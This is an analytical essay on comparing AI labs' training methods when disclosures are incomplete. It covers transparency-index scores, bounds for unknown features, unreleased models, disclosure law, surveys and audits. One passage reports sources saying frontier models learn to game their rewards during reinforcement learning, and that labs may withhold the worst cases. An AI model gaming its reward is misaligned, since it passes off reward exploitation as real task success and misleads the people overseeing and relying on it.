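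Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a final average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 index kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55, and made several others stricter. The companies changed too, and newcomers xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, at 14. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both years lost points, including OpenAI, which fell by 14, and Meta, which fell by 29, but these losses also partly reflect the new indicators. A simpler sign of growing secrecy is that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

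The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. A journal published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026, but without new scores. The December 2025 scores describe each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they are better evidence of the companies' habits than of what is known about their current models.

### What the leading labs disclose

Four groups of indicators matter most for comparing methods. The table converts the published percentages into points and adds them up.

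| | Data acquisition (12) | Data properties (5) | Compute (9) | Model information (4) | Total (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Google | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| IBM | 12 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 30 |

Model information includes basic properties such as the model's size and architecture, and any models it derives from. OpenAI, Google and xAI scored zero for it. Google, xAI and Alibaba each earned their single compute point by naming their compute provider, which reveals almost nothing about how they train models.

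A developer can also earn a point for information that isn't public if it explains that it lacks the information and names the company that has it.

IBM's perfect score shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business. But IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company with a model of that size has less to lose from disclosure than a frontier lab does. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about compute for the models thought to use the most of it. A study that includes only well-documented models will therefore tend to leave out frontier models.

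### Bounds for missing features

Suppose an analyst compares two labs on 20 features. Both labs disclose 12 of these, and 9 of the 12 match. Skipping the unknown features, as Gower's formula does, gives a similarity of 9/12 = 0.75. But the eight other features could all differ or all match, so the true similarity could be anywhere from

9/20 = 0.45 to (9 + 8)/20 = 0.85

The distance between the bounds, 0.40, is the share of features that are unknown. Checking the 12 known features more carefully won't reduce it. If *h* is the share of hidden features that match, the true similarity is (9 + 8h)/20:

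| Share of hidden features that match | True similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.55 |
| 75%, the same as for disclosed features | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.85 |

As with suspected copying, the analyst should publish the whole range and justify any preferred value of *h*. It also helps to work out how many hidden features must match for a given conclusion to hold. The conclusion that the labs match on more than half of the features requires at least two of the eight hidden features to match, which is a fairly safe assumption. For the labs to match on 80%, at least seven of the hidden features must match.

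Bounds can also show that a ranking is unreliable. Suppose a second pair of labs discloses 18 of the 20 features, and 12 of those match. Their naive similarity is 0.67, which is lower than the first pair's. But their true similarity is between 0.60 and 0.70, and the first pair's could be as low as 0.45, so the data don't show which pair is more alike.

The average for several labs can have tighter bounds than any one pair. If three labs each secretly choose between two options, at least two must choose the same one, so at least one of the three pairs matches. Suppose every pair of the three labs has the figures in the first example, and each hidden feature has only two options. The average similarity then can't be lower than (9 + 8/3)/20 = 0.58, although a single pair could still be at 0.45. The analyst should find the lowest and highest averages by filling in the whole table in different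 ways, instead of averaging the bounds for each pair.

The transparency index gives a rough idea of how wide real bounds would be. In the four groups above, Anthropic and Google can have at most three points in common, all for data acquisition. If the 30 indicators were the features in a comparison, at least 27 would be unknown for this pair, and the bounds would be at least 0.90 apart. For DeepSeek and Meta, they would be at least 0.73 apart. Some of the indicators, such as water use, have little to do with method, and a lab may get no point for a partial answer that would still help an analyst. Even so, disclosures alone provide far too little information for a useful score comparing the leading closed labs.

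### Why the missing features aren't random

Labs have reasons for what they hide, so the features they disclose are not a random sample, and the naive score is likely to be biased. A lab that has found an unusual way to train a model has more to lose by publishing it than a lab using a standard technique. The disclosed features would then be mostly ordinary ones, making the labs look more alike than they are.

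Labs also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to how distinctive their methods are. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Labs that all copied the same websites could each have this legal reason to hide their sources. Several labs might also keep quiet about training on a competitor's outputs.

Labs may not know which of their methods are distinctive. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, but can't see their training data. If two labs independently discovered the same technique, each might keep it secret, thinking no other lab had it.

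It therefore makes sense to choose *h* separately for each kind of feature. Suppose five of the eight hidden features are about data and three are about training techniques. If 80% of the data features match but only 30% of the techniques do, the true similarity is (9 + 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.3)/20 ≈ 0.70. These percentages are guesses, but stating them lets readers dispute them. Secrecy probably does make labs' training techniques look more similar than they are, but it could easily make their data look less similar.

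Marketing also adds bias because companies like to announce features that set them apart, so the features they disclose may differ more between companies than the ones they don't. Trade secrets and selective publishing affect comparisons based on patents and papers in much the same ways.

### When outsiders fill the gaps with estimates

Public estimates can be wrong, which matters if an analyst uses them to fill in unknown values. On December 4, 2026, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same figure to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

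Errors in estimating undisclosed values can make labs look more alike than they are. If an analyst estimates Anthropic's compute by assuming that it is about as efficient as OpenAI, the two labs will look alike. Analysts should label each estimated value, give a range for it, and also calculate the result without it.

Anthropic's statement doesn't fill in the missing values. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for the largest Claude models to have exceeded the limit. An analyst still can't be sure that any particular model is below it.

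If the limit did apply to a particular model, it would narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose another lab's model used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the table measures compute on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷. With no information about the Claude model's compute, the distance between the two models could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Knowing that the Claude model used less than 10²⁶ raises the minimum to (26.7 − 26)/2 = 0.35, so a lab can help an analyst without disclosing an exact figure.

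Outsiders sometimes can't compare two labs even when both disclose the same feature. OpenAI published figures for 13 models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Anthropic responded soon after with similar figures for its own models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI used text from its own codebase. Anthropic used a different dataset, so the losses of 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 don't show which model predicts text better.

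Changes within each lab are more useful. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives the losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

| | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |

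At both labs, the later model was much more capable than the earlier one, although its pretraining loss had barely changed. This suggests that both labs were getting large gains from post-training, which is a broad similarity in method. This evidence doesn't show whether they used the same training tasks or algorithms.

### Released models are a selected sample

Tests of model behaviour have a similar problem, because outsiders can test only the models that labs release. In November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release (Mills, 2026).

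Anthropic's figures support this. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on AECI in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI also reported an internal model with a loss of 0.732, lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, but Anthropic had no capability score for it.

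Labs' choices about which models to release could hide differences in method. Suppose one lab trains two models, one with method A and one with method B, while a second lab trains one with method A and one with method C. If both labs release only their method A models, outsiders will see two labs using the same method. Yet if each of the first lab's models is compared with each of the second's, only one of the four pairs matches.

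Secrecy could also hide similarities. Two labs might be experimenting with the same new method and holding back every model that uses it. According to Mills' sources, researchers are struggling with models that learn to game their rewards in reinforcement learning. If labs tend to withhold the models with the worst reward gaming, outsiders will underestimate how common it is and how many labs use the training methods that cause it.

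The bounds from the earlier example don't cover unannounced models, because an analyst can't count the missing features of a model without knowing it exists. A study should describe its result as a comparison of models released by a certain date. Leaving out unreleased models may become a bigger limitation, since some people at the labs want to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

### What the law requires

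The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the information an analyst would need. Developers of general-purpose models must document each model's architecture, training methods, main design choices, data and compute, and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

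EU officials could therefore fill in much of the feature table for models on the European market. But the Act gives them access so they can supervise developers, and it requires them to protect trade secrets, so it doesn't guarantee that they will publish a comparison.

Companies that signed the EU's AI code of practice scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that didn't, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to disclosures about how people use the models. The researchers began gathering information before the EU law's requirements took effect in August 2025, so the scores are a poor test of the law.

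California requires less. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish reports on matters such as intended uses, and large developers must also publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The law doesn't require developers to disclose training recipes, and it lets them redact trade secrets. Another state law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data.

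Anthropic's compute figures suggest that most of its 2026 models fall below the SB 53 threshold. Since June, the company has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to IT之家. A lower threshold would bring more models under the law, but it wouldn't help much to measure methodological diversity unless the reports also covered methods.

The main commercial objection to public disclosure is that competitors would copy what they read. McCandlish acknowledged that even disclosing a limit on compute hurt Anthropic's competitive position, but thought the issue was important enough to justify publishing it.

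The security objection is that a published method could help someone build a dangerous model. backslashN worries that if frontier models need less compute than people thought, developers with smaller, unmonitored computer clusters could use published discoveries.

These objections are strong against disclosing a complete recipe, but weaker against disclosing coarse categories, such as whether a lab uses human ratings. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index describe how they protect their model weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason to withhold other information. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosure at this level reduces security little or not at all.

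### Confidential surveys

A neutral organisation could ask every lab the same questions, compare the answers and publish only a summary. In the earlier example, suppose it reported that between two and four of the eight hidden features matched. The bounds would narrow from 0.45–0.85 to 0.55–0.65, and nobody outside the organisation would learn which ones matched. The organisation could also set common definitions and tests to make figures such as pretraining loss comparable.

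There are so few frontier labs that even a simple count can reveal what competitors do. If a survey of four labs reports that only one uses a certain technique, that lab learns that none of its competitors do, and if three use it, the fourth learns that all of its competitors do. An average over many features and all pairs of labs would reveal much less.

Survey researchers sometimes protect people's answers by adding random errors. Suppose each lab gives its true yes-or-no answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. If *r* is the reported share of yes answers, the estimate of the true share is

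(r − 0.25) / 0.5

The standard error would be less than 3 percentage points with 1,000 respondents but about 39 points with five labs, so the estimate for any single question would be almost worthless. Cryptographic methods can instead let labs calculate a joint total without revealing their individual answers to anyone. But labs could still give false answers, and competitors could still draw conclusions from the total.

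Lawyers for a lab fighting a copyright case might also object, fearing that a court would order the survey organisation to hand over the lab's answers about training data. Regulators might be wary of competitors exchanging technical information through an intermediary. Leaving out questions about data sources could avoid some of these problems, but the survey would then miss one of the most likely causes of shared mistakes.

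### Audits

An auditor could check the answers against a lab's records and include unreleased models. Auditors may soon have some of the access they would need. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also included auditing and embedded evaluators in his proposed principles for AI legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

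These plans are mainly about safety and the pace of development. Anthropic's proposed measurements cover how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) similarly proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use compute and have an independent auditor verify the figures. Two labs could divide their compute identically and still train their models differently, so auditors would need separate questions to measure diversity.

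In the simplest approach, one auditor would fill in a feature table for several labs, using the same definitions for each. The auditor could work on each lab's own computers and take away only category codes, such as "human ratings" or "AI ratings". But one person would still know several competitors' secrets and could leak them, take a job at one of the labs or become a target for spies. Using a different auditor at each lab would reduce that risk, but the auditors might classify the same method differently.

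### Delayed publication

Labs could also agree to publish their methods after a fixed period, perhaps two years. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published some old information voluntarily. Anthropic's loss figures go back to Claude 1, from March 2023, and OpenAI's go back to GPT-3.5.

If labs later reveal details of older models, analysts could make better assumptions about current secrets. Suppose the labs in the first example eventually reveal all eight hidden features, and three of them match. The true similarity was then 12/20 = 0.60 rather than 0.75, and *h* was 3/8 = 37.5%. One pair would be too little evidence, but the same pattern across many pairs would be a reason to use a low *h* for current models too, though labs' reasons for secrecy can change.

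Delaying disclosure reduces the commercial harm to a lab, but some objections last longer. A lab could still face a copyright claim over old training data, and an old method could become more dangerous as computing power gets cheaper. Labs would probably insist on exceptions for these cases, so some of the most important information would stay secret.

Labs can stop disclosing information they once volunteered. AI21 Labs reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, so researchers should keep dated copies of whatever labs publish. A binding schedule for delayed disclosure would be more reliable. The delay would also give labs less opportunity to copy one another's current methods, since such copying could reduce the diversity that analysts are trying to measure.
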